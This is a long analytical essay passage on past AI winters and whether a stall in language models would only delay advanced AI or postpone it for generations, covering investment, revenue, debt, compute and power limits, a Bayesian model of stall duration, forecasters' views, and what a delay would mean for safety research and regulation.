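In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) show how selective these histories are. They put sixteen published diagrams of AI's ups and downs on one scale, from −10 (deepest winter) to +10 (peak summer). The diagrams generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web, a plan to label information on web pages so that programs could reason about it and carry out tasks for users. The Semantic Web attracted a great deal of research between 2000 and 2010 and then faded.

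The omission is real, although Hyvönen has worked on the Semantic Web for many years and has a reason to want it remembered. The omission affects the estimate because the dates of the winter depend on which research people count as AI. The list of AI stalls also lacks an unfinished one, perhaps because the Semantic Web didn't lead to ChatGPT.

Artificial life and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, are also missing for the same reason. Haigh shows in Communications of the ACM that people wrote about cybernetics less and less during the 1970s. Adding these two fields and the Semantic Web to the nine AI cases, with all three additions counted as unfinished stalls, raises the median from 14 years to 20.

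The median also depends on when it is calculated. A calculation in 2011, before the second neural network stall had ended and before the self-driving slump, would have given 20 years as well.

The list also omits the shortest stalls, which makes the estimate too long. When a technique stops improving for a year and then recovers, nobody writes a history of it. Many permanent stalls are missing too, and there is no good way to tell which omission affects the estimate more.

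The cases also overlap. Expert systems, Japan's logic machines and the American robot vehicles all got into trouble between 1987 and 1995, partly because the same people had raised the same expectations. One group at IBM did much to restart both speech recognition and translation. Counting the first three as one unfinished case leaves the AI median at 14 years, but that median is based on only seven cases.

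### Whether the AI stalls had a common cause

If the AI stalls had one technical cause, researchers could check whether language models share it. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar make the most ambitious proposal. They sort the mathematical obstacles into three groups. A method may be unable to represent the answer, as a single-layer network can't represent XOR. It may be able to represent the answer but have no feasible way of finding it. Or it may find an answer that fits the examples but isn't guaranteed to work on new ones. They say a method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these obstacles apply at once, given the available data and computing power.

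They present such weaknesses as necessary but not sufficient for a method to collapse as the dominant methods did in the winters. Many methods with the same weaknesses never collapse. Chess programs, for example, kept improving even though there are roughly 10¹²³ ways to play a game, far too many for any computer to check.

The third obstacle is the least convincing. According to a classical formula in the paper, a network with 10,000 weights needs about 32 million labelled examples to guarantee that its error on new cases will be within five percentage points of its error on those examples. At the same rate, AlexNet would have needed about 190 billion photographs. It was trained on 1.2 million and still won its competition easily. Without such a guarantee, researchers can't prove that a method will work, but it still may.

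The definition also doesn't clearly separate winters from booms. Training a neural network is still infeasible in the worst case, and the classical guarantees are still useless for large networks, so on a literal reading today's models face two of the three obstacles. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar avoid this result by also requiring that no known training method succeed reliably within the budget. This requirement is sensible, but it makes the answer depend more on experience with real systems than on the theorems.

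Even the claim of necessity doesn't hold for every stall in the table. DARPA stopped funding its speech programme after one system had arguably met the target, and cancelled the robot vehicle while it was still improving. Economic explanations fit these cases better, such as James Hendler's view that earlier funding cuts and cheaper hardware contributed to the 1980s winter. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), which summarises this view, warns that judging whether such conditions have returned is partly subjective.

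The capability stalls seem to have had two main causes. Rule-based translation, expert systems and Cyc needed more hand-written knowledge than people could supply, and where progress resumed, it came from methods that learned from data. Neural networks already learned from data but lacked first a training rule and then computing power, and both times they recovered while keeping their basic design. This account covers only a handful of cases and is easier to see now than it would have been in 1990, but it is a better explanation than the mathematical barriers of which methods recovered.

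## How a stall in language models would differ from earlier AI winters

Language models don't rely on hand-written knowledge, so they avoid the shortage of it that limited earlier AI systems. They also support a far larger industry than any earlier AI boom did. The industry's size could soften a stall, because so many people use and pay for the models, or deepen it, because companies have borrowed and promised so much money.

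### Better models and falling shares in late 2026

In late 2026 the models were improving quickly while investors were losing confidence in the companies behind them. Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, measure progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. They reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, so progress may be slower in other kinds of work, but these results show rapid improvement rather than a stall.

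AI shares peaked in early October and then fell sharply. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 10% below its record (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, Associated Press, 2026). Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had lost more than 40% (*U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, Xinhua, 2026). Prices then partly recovered, and the Nasdaq-100, an index made up largely of technology companies, ended November still up about 7% for the year (*Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak*, EconoTimes, 2026).

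Shares fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. That was nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The company's revenue had hardly changed in two months, and the response to its newest model, GPT-6.2, had been muted (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

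Several causes of the slide, such as high interest rates and an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts, had little to do with how well the models worked. The cool response to GPT-6.2 is more worrying, because a stall could begin with customers who don't care about the next improvement. But that response came from one company's customers over two months, and some of them may have moved to a competitor.

A fall in share prices also differs from a funding stall, because no AI company loses cash when one investor sells Nvidia shares to another. But low prices make it harder for companies to raise more cash.

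### Revenue and users

Senator compares the AI boom of the 1980s with today's and finds today's far larger. The table adds sales and hardware to Senator's figures for investment:

| Measure | 1980s | 2020s | Increase after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in a year | About $1 billion (1985) | $252 billion (2024) | About 86-fold |
| Sales in a year | $74 million (1985) | About $118 billion (late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | About 500-fold |
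| Specialised computers or chips | $200 million (Lisp machines, 1986) | Over $200 billion (Nvidia, year to January 2026) | About 350-fold |

The comparison is rough. The 1985 figure covers expert systems, while the 2024 figure covers corporate investment in all kinds of AI. The recent sales figure is OpenAI's $50 billion plus four times the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported the $17 billion from Anthropic's securities filing.

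Most early buyers of expert-system shells were research groups and government contractors trying out the technology, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. If models stopped improving, people could still use the current ones, and many would have reason to keep paying for them.

Still, high sales don't guarantee that customers will pay for the next generation of models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing by 144% in the quarter before. That is still very fast, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Stanford University's five-yearly AI100 report, by a panel of experts, concluded that AI was "not yet paying its way", since its effects did not show up in national economic data or in companies' returns (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

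Senator points out that expert systems for medical diagnosis did little for doctors' productivity, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. A language model that drafts a contract in seconds may similarly save a law firm little time if most of the firm's work is negotiating. Revenue is unlikely to collapse to almost nothing from today's scale, but it could level off well below what developers need to keep scaling.

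### Private investors instead of governments

Governments paid for most AI research before the 1980s, so one critical report could severely reduce a field's funding. The ALPAC report, for example, helped end nearly all American funding for machine translation. No single funder has that much power over language models. Total US federal spending on AI research in 1988, adjusted for inflation, was about 1/350 of corporate investment in AI in 2024.

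Private investors can all withdraw at the same time because they read the same news and compare themselves with one another. The expert-systems boom also relied heavily on company money and collapsed within a few years, while government research budgets held up for longer.

The investor David Cahn doubts that anyone would quickly step in. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) writes that many venture capital funds spent their whole budgets in 2026 and may lack both the money and the nerve to buy when prices are low. Governments might step in if they feared losing ground to a rival country, as the United States did in 1983. Private funding makes AI less dependent on the verdict of one hostile committee, but it also exposes the field more to investor panic.

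### More researchers, and AI that does research

Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. In 2024, almost 20,000 attended NeurIPS, the leading conference on neural networks, in person or online. Small groups ended several of the earlier stalls, and a field this large should contain more such groups.

During earlier booms, AI systems could not do AI research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If funding fell, a laboratory could replace some of the researchers it lost with copies of a model it already had.

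These systems would help less if the shortage were of computing power, because testing new ideas still requires training models. They may also be worse at recognising a neglected idea than at carrying out a well-defined experiment. METR's longest time horizons are for tasks with checkable answers, and nobody could have checked in 1974 that backpropagation would one day be worth billions of dollars. But a model can try hundreds of unfashionable ideas on a small scale without putting anyone's career at risk. Past winters are no guide to how much this help would shorten a stall, and that is the best reason to distrust the 14-year median of the earlier AI cases.

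### Chips that would outlast their owners

Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips sit in large data centres alongside other computers, as Senator notes, and a bankruptcy wouldn't switch them off.

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 and expects it to last five years, so it has to recover $6,000 a year. If the chip and its cooling use one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $700. The company has to earn $6,700 a year before paying for staff and buildings. If it goes bankrupt and someone else buys the chip for $3,000, the new owner needs only $1,300 a year. Computing would then cost renters about a fifth as much, including researchers who could not afford it during the boom.

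The benefit of leftover chips would fade within a few years. If the price of computing halves every two years, a chip bought six years later would do eight times as much for the same money. Old chips also break, and their electricity may eventually cost more than their work is worth. Buildings and power lines last longer. Leftover chips could sustain AI work through a downturn as short as the one in self-driving cars, but not through one that lasted 14 years.

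### The crash of 2000 to 2002

The internet industry has already been through a crash of this kind. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, partly because many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it about 2,000-fold in three years. The companies were right that traffic would grow very fast, but they had built for much faster growth than actually occurred. Traffic was doubling about once a year, which multiplies it only eightfold in three years.

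| Measure | 2000 | Low point, or 2003 if it kept growing | Back to its 2000 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite share index | 5,049 | 1,114 (2002) | 2015 |
| American venture capital | About $105 billion | About $20 billion (2003) | 2018 |
| Internet users worldwide | About 400 million | Almost 800 million | Never fell |
| American online retail sales | About $28 billion | About $57 billion | Never fell |

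Global Crossing, which had laid fibre between continents, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million. The cables kept working, and cheap capacity helped make services such as online video possible. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but the company's sales nearly doubled between 2000 and 2003.

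The crash shows that investment in a technology can collapse while its use keeps growing. By the definitions used here, it was a funding stall without a capability stall. AI use could likewise keep growing, since companies and households could keep finding new tasks for the models they already had.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to improving the models. Engineers could send more data through existing fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. The internet also became more useful as more people joined it, even if the network stayed the same. A language model doesn't gain new abilities just because more people use it, and improving it has so far required growing amounts of computing power.

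### Commitments and debt

AI companies have also promised far more money than they have. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Nobody in the expert-systems boom took on obligations of this size. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to nearly $90 billion a year.

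The companies that build data centres are also in debt. On 5 November 2026 the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). AI spending had turned cash flow negative even at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026).

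Cahn argues that AI start-ups are less able to survive a downturn than software firms were in 2022. Those firms spent mostly on staff, so they could lay people off and wait for better times. AI start-ups spend almost all their money on chips, and they would have no product if they stopped.

Several things could soften the effects of a stall. Firms that rent out chips said in November that they had customers lined up for years, even as analysts lowered their forecasts of AI spending (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Alphabet, Meta and Amazon also have large businesses that don't depend on language models, and a supplier would usually rather renegotiate a contract than bankrupt its biggest customer. But many of the customers waiting for chips are AI companies that pay with investors' money, so demand could fall quickly if investors withdrew.

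### What happens to progress if budgets stop growing

Speech recognition improved throughout the 1990s, when AI funding was scarce, because its developers could rely on computers getting cheaper. Language models have also benefited from cheaper computing, but most of their growth in scale has come from bigger budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so each dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

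If budgets stayed flat and compute per dollar kept doubling about every two years, a tenfold increase in compute would take about six and a half years instead of less than a year and a half. If budgets halved and stayed there, developers would need about two years to afford their old training runs again.

That leaves out better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year. Combined with cheaper chips, this would give flat-budget developers the equivalent of four times as much compute a year, compared with fourteen times when budgets are growing. Improvement tends to follow the logarithm of compute, so the ratio of the two speeds is

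$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 14} \approx 0.53$$

On these assumptions, a freeze in spending would slow progress to about half its present pace. This estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers discover many of the better algorithms by running experiments on the growing supply of chips, and a deep cut in spending would slow that work too.

### Power, chips and data

Physical limits could slow scaling even if funding continues. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could do training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips, and then data. If training runs grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's in 2022, they would reach that size in about 2028. These estimates have wide ranges, so they are a reason to expect difficulty around the end of the decade rather than in a particular year.

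Epoch AI also expected developers to use up all public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. The AI100 panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, thinks the shortage has already begun. Constantin reports that the panel found there was too little new, high-quality data for scaling and that compute for the leading models was too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

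This is compatible with METR's results, since a method can still work well after it becomes expensive, and giving models more time to reason is a form of scaling.

Local opposition could tighten the limit on power and buildings. Data centre cancellations doubled and halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). After the American midterm elections in November, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk (Reuters). That would delay growth in the United States by perhaps a year or two.

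### Concentration on one method

A stall would also last longer if everyone were working on the method that had stalled. Senator counted the papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in their titles at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The 2025 conference accepted about 3,000 papers in its main programme, so the 264 were roughly 9% of the total.

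Paper titles understate how much research concentrates on language models, because many papers use a language model without naming it in the title. But the field is so large that even a small share of it is many people. If one in ten people at NeurIPS worked on something unrelated to current language models, that would be about 2,000 people, twice as many as registered for the field's main conference in 1977.

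A more important difference may be that alternative research is now harder to separate from AI. Neural networks survived the 1990s partly under other names, but today most of the likely successors to language models carry the AI label. Senator lists several from a 2025 white paper, including chips modelled on the brain and systems that combine neural networks with logic. Investors leaving AI might abandon these along with language models, even if nothing was wrong with the alternatives.

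### How the boom might end

Senator describes three endings: disillusionment, realism and explosion. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely. Under realism, language models would become one component among many, much as rule processing became a feature of databases after the 1980s. Under disillusionment, companies would shut down pilot projects and researchers would again stop using the name AI. Senator also worries that competition will push companies to deploy models before they understand the risks. A disaster could then lead to broad regulation and a loss of research funding, even if the models were still improving.

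The three endings can overlap, however. Senator gives the internet as an example of an explosion, a boom that delivers what it promised, "although with growing pains", which included an 80% fall in venture capital. Someone judging the internet in October 2002 would have called it a disillusionment, so a crash in AI shares would be weak evidence of which ending will follow.

In March 2023 a researcher in AI governance put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. The researcher argued mainly that models were already useful and would get cheaper, so spending could continue even if the best models stopped improving. Demand has since grown. At the time, OpenAI expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024, and by late 2026 its revenue was running at fifty times that annual rate.

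No such fall in investment had appeared by early December 2026, despite the drop in share prices. But the definition is easy to meet. The forecaster noted in the same forecast that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, and Stanford's annual AI Index shows a fall of more than 40% between 2021 and 2023. Hardly anyone would call either period a winter, since the first came three years after AlexNet and the second included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecaster later conceded that the definition was broader than the usual meaning of a winter.

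A 5% chance looks too low for a halving of investment, given two near misses in a decade and companies that are now much deeper in debt. It may be reasonable for a winter like that of the late 1980s. If investment reached $1 trillion in a year and then fell by half, AI would still get about twice as much money as in 2024.

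## Whether the precedents point to a delay or a lasting reprieve

Investment in AI could fall by half and still pay for a lot of research. But if the models themselves stopped improving, it is unclear whether advanced AI would arrive some years late or not for generations. People can cite the earlier AI winters as evidence for a delay, or Concorde as evidence for a lasting reprieve.

### The argument from past winters

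The case for a delay goes like this:

1. AI has stalled several times before.
2. Each time, progress resumed.
3. A stall in language models would be the same kind of event.
4. So progress would resume, and advanced AI would only be delayed.

Fewer of AI's past stalls involved capability than talk of winters suggests. British AI research, DARPA's speech programme and the military robot vehicles lost their funding, but it isn't clear that they had stopped making progress, so their recoveries are little help in predicting when researchers will get past a technical obstacle. That leaves five clear capability stalls: machine translation, neural networks (twice), expert systems and Japan's logic machines.

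AI as a whole recovered in all five precedents, but expert systems and logic machines never did. The record is also weaker evidence that a stall would be temporary than it looks, because nobody would be citing AI winters if AI had died out.

Even if progress resumes, it may stop again before anyone builds advanced AI. Neural networks recovered in 1986 and were losing favour again by the late 1990s. Suppose two stalls lie ahead, separated by five years of progress, and each lasts 14 years, the median for the AI cases. Advanced AI would arrive at least 33 years after the first stall began.

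It is harder to judge whether a stall in language models would resemble the earlier ones. Neural networks recovered in 2012 partly because computing had become far cheaper while few people were using it to train them. Language model developers have already used up much of that kind of spare capacity. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories. Chip production might then grow by only 20% a year and chip efficiency by 30%, so the computing power available for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold in recent years.

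On the other hand, less may remain to be done now than in past stalls. When machine translation stalled in the 1960s, programs could not tell whether "pen" meant a writing pen or a playpen. The best public models now complete half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

The past winters therefore suggest that a delay is more likely than a lasting reprieve, but they don't show whether the delay would last five years or fifty.

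### The argument from lasting plateaus

The opposing case has the same form:

1. Some technologies have stopped advancing for decades, although people would have liked better ones.
2. They stopped because further progress cost more than anyone would pay, or because of a physical limit.
3. Scaling would stop for one of these reasons.
4. So advanced AI would not arrive for generations.

The facts about these technologies are mostly right, although crewed flights to the Moon have since resumed. But people chose these examples because they had stalled. Scaling could also end for the same reasons. On the 2020 curve, ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 11%, and at some point customers may not pay for that improvement.

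The end of scaling would not by itself imply a lasting reprieve, because scaling is only one way of building advanced AI. Processor clock speeds never resumed their earlier growth, but total computing power kept growing by other means. Concluding that a reprieve would last requires assuming that nobody will find another method for generations. That is a strong assumption when tens of thousands of people are working on AI and the human brain shows that human-level thinking is physically possible. But it isn't absurd, since people could see from birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

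Both sides could be right about their own examples. Hand-written rules never became a good way to translate general text, but machines now translate it well by other methods. Scaling might likewise reach a lasting plateau while advanced AI is only delayed.

### How the odds change as a stall goes on

Nobody could be sure at the start of a stall whether it was temporary, but each year without a recovery would be evidence that it wasn't. Let q be the chance, judged at the start, that the stall is lasting. Suppose that temporary stalls end at a constant yearly rate r, so that a share e^(−rt) of them are still running after t years. If progress hasn't resumed by then, Bayes' rule gives

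$$P(\text{lasting}) = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,e^{-rt}}$$

Two of the nine AI stalls have never ended, so q might be roughly 0.2. The seven that ended lasted a median of ten years, which suggests r is about 0.07.

If 20 of 100 stalls like this were lasting and 80 were temporary, and half of the temporary ones ended within ten years, 60 stalls would remain. Twenty of those, or one third, would be lasting.

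| Years without resumption | Temporary stalls still running | Lasting stalls | Chance that the stall is lasting | Chance that it ends in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 17% |

On these numbers, a stall would still be twice as likely to be temporary as permanent after ten years without progress, so ten years would be a poor reason to relax. After twenty years, the odds would be equal. The first neural network stall had lasted about twenty years when it ended in 1986, so someone using this model that year would have given it a 50% chance of being permanent.

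The results depend heavily on the two inputs:

| Assumptions | Chance of a lasting stall after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2, ten-year median | 33% | 50% |
| q = 0.05, ten-year median | 10% | 17% |
| q = 0.5, ten-year median | 67% | 80% |
| q = 0.2, five-year median | 50% | 80% |
| q = 0.2, twenty-year median | 26% | 33% |

The five-year median is worth considering because AI can now help with research. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which AI doesn't produce the conceptual breakthroughs that further progress requires, but doubles the speed of the people looking for them. Doubling r would shorten temporary stalls. It would also make a long stall stronger evidence that no solution exists, because people would probably have found one sooner.

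The model leaves out a lot, including changes in the rate at which stalls end. That rate probably rose for neural networks in the 2000s as graphics chips improved, and probably fell for American reactors as experienced builders retired.

The model also leaves out the reason for the stall, which may be more informative than how long the stall has lasted. Engineers in 2004 understood why clock speeds had stopped rising, so they didn't have to wait ten years to suspect that the change was permanent. A chip shortage would suggest that a stall in AI was temporary, while finding that much larger models were no better than small ones would suggest that scaling had permanently stopped working.

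The value of q is the weakest part. Expert systems and logic machines never recovered, so they suggest how often a single method stalls for good. The chance that every approach to advanced AI stalls for good should be lower, but there is no record from which to estimate it.

Finally, someone has to decide when the stall began. In late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models, and many people concluded that scaling was over. Narayanan and colleagues called this premature, because nobody outside the companies knew which remedies the companies had tried. Training models to reason was already producing large gains, so anyone who dated a stall from those reports would have had to withdraw the claim within months.

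### What forecasters expect

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't expect a stall. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median date for an earlier milestone, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

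In a 2025 debate, Kokotajlo also said that if no such transformation came this decade, progress would at least taper off, in what he called "a bit of an AI winter", and advanced AI could take quite a long time. A forecaster would then have to spread the probability of its arrival thinly over decades instead of concentrating most of it in the next few years. He reasoned from the cost of training. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million, and costs had risen about 300-fold in the five years since. Another 300-fold increase would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford.

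80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion, with rough probabilities. It assigns 40% to AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, 30% to it arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. If the fast scenario fails, the remaining probability splits evenly between arrival before 2036 and something slower. The author warns that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

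The argument about money is less certain than the one about chips. If AI revenue reached trillions of dollars, companies could pay for enormous training runs, but they would still have to wait for factories and power stations to be built. They would also run short of researchers, since later discoveries tend to take more people. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and researchers slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. That would be a long delay rather than a lasting reprieve, because progress would continue throughout.

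Another writer concerned about AI safety asked in 2025 whether a winter might only delay advanced AI from 2030 to 2040. The writer argued that OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build advanced AI, and that a shortage of money would slow them without changing their aim. Past cases support only part of this argument. Doug Lenat pursued Cyc for about four decades and never reached his goal, so a determined person can keep a project going for decades and still lack the idea it needs. Determined companies would quickly adopt a new method once somebody found one, but their determination is no reason to expect that discovery within ten years.

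Other people expect current methods to fall short. In a June 2025 debate, Gary Marcus argued that researchers still hadn't solved basic problems of thinking that he had described in 2001 (summarized in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, 2025). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that month that it was hard to get humanlike work out of language models because they lacked some fundamental abilities, such as learning continually from experience (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one side argues that today's models don't originate ideas as people do.

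Claims about what language models will never do have a poor record. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. As 80,000 Hours points out, GPT-4 could easily answer questions about this the following year. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is evidence against the view that they can't find new ideas. The critics have a stronger case about long, poorly defined jobs, where nobody can quickly check whether the model did well.

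Hardly any of these writers expects a reprieve lasting generations. Ege Erdil thinks advanced AI will take several decades to arrive but still expects it to transform society. 80,000 Hours considers his case against its arriving soon probably the most influential one. In a debate with Kokotajlo on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), Arvind Narayanan also talks about decades, but for a different reason. He expects the models to keep improving while companies, laws and habits take a long time to adapt. He also doubts that AI could ever far surpass people at tasks such as writing, where the limits come from knowledge of the world and disagreement about what is good, not computing power.

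This agreement is only modest evidence against a lasting reprieve, because people who think advanced AI is centuries away seldom bother to forecast it.

### What five, ten or twenty years would be worth

People who worry about advanced AI value a delay mainly because it gives time to prepare. Part of that preparation is technical research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment) and how to prevent harm even from systems that don't (control). In the debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo said he would feel "much more optimistic" with another 15 years before AI surpassed the best people at every important mental task, because both kinds of research would have had more time. Narayanan agreed on this point.

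If Kokotajlo's median is right, safety researchers have about two years from the end of 2026. A five-year delay would give them seven. Funding might fall at the same time, however, so it is worth asking how large a fall would cancel the gain. If the amount of safety work done each year fell by a share x for the whole period, a delay of D years would leave total work unchanged when

$$(2 + D)(1 - x) = 2$$

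| Delay | Years to prepare | Fall in yearly work that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 | 71% |
| 10 years | 12 | 83% |
| 20 years | 22 | 91% |

By this crude measure, a delay helps unless safety work nearly collapses. The measure assumes all work is equally useful, but some tasks take a set number of years no matter how many people work on them. Five years is long enough to train a new group of doctoral students or pass a major law. The European Union's AI Act took just over three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Treaties can take longer. Countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

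Plan A, a proposal from Kokotajlo's group, would replace the race between developers with about a decade of slower, more open development. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable given enough time. But an accidental stall would be a poor substitute, because nobody would have agreed to be open about their work and nobody would know when the stall would end. Progress could resume suddenly, as it did with AlexNet in 2012.

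Some preparation would also be wasted if progress resumed through a new method. A technique for checking a language model's written reasoning would be useless for a system that didn't write any. Company liability, security rules and independent testing are more likely to remain useful. Narayanan cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. A long delay would allow time for many more such cases to establish who pays when AI causes harm.

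*Do confident short timelines make sense?* includes the argument that safety work focuses too much on plans for advanced AI arriving within ten years and neglects plans that would help only if it arrived later. A twenty-year delay would make that neglect harmful.

Governments could also lengthen a delay deliberately. If chips were scarce and a few companies owned most of them, governments would have years to bring the largest data centres under their control and restrict what people trained there. Such restrictions could turn a temporary stall into a lasting reprieve for political rather than technical reasons.

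### What a stall could cost safety work

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has warned that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. A crash would therefore reduce donations just as the stall began. If the crash halved the pace of safety work, a five-year delay would still allow 75% more work in total than no delay. But researchers who leave for other jobs may not come back, and new ones take years to train.

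Lost credibility could do more damage. People who had warned of advanced AI by 2030 would look wrong in 2031, and critics would call them alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. Companies that oppose regulation would have reason to repeat the charge. Politicians would find it easier to put off new laws once the danger seemed distant. People who had given probabilities and described the slow scenario in advance could defend themselves better than those who had named a single date.

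Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that if progress came to depend on new ideas rather than more compute, those thresholds would be harder to defend, and smaller companies and universities could compete with the largest developers. They welcome this, but regulators would have many more laboratories to watch.

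*The Prospect of an AI Winter*, the source of the 5% forecast mentioned earlier, still favours a stall. Its author works on AI governance and would expect to lose that job in a winter, but would be relieved to see one because humanity seems so unprepared.

Past winters offer little evidence about how a stall would affect work on the dangers of advanced AI, because hardly anyone was doing such work when those winters began. The mathematician I. J. Good had warned in 1965 that people might need to keep an "ultraintelligent machine" under control, but no organised research followed. In the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility criticised the military plans behind Strategic Computing. By the 1990s the group was working mostly on privacy and other civil liberties, although the end of the Cold War may explain that shift better than the AI winter does.

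The slump after 1987 didn't stop people from thinking about advanced AI. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge published a well-known essay on superhuman intelligence in 1993, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later a centre of alignment research, in 2000. But the field remained tiny until neural networks revived. In 2015, three years after AlexNet, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, which paid for 37 projects.
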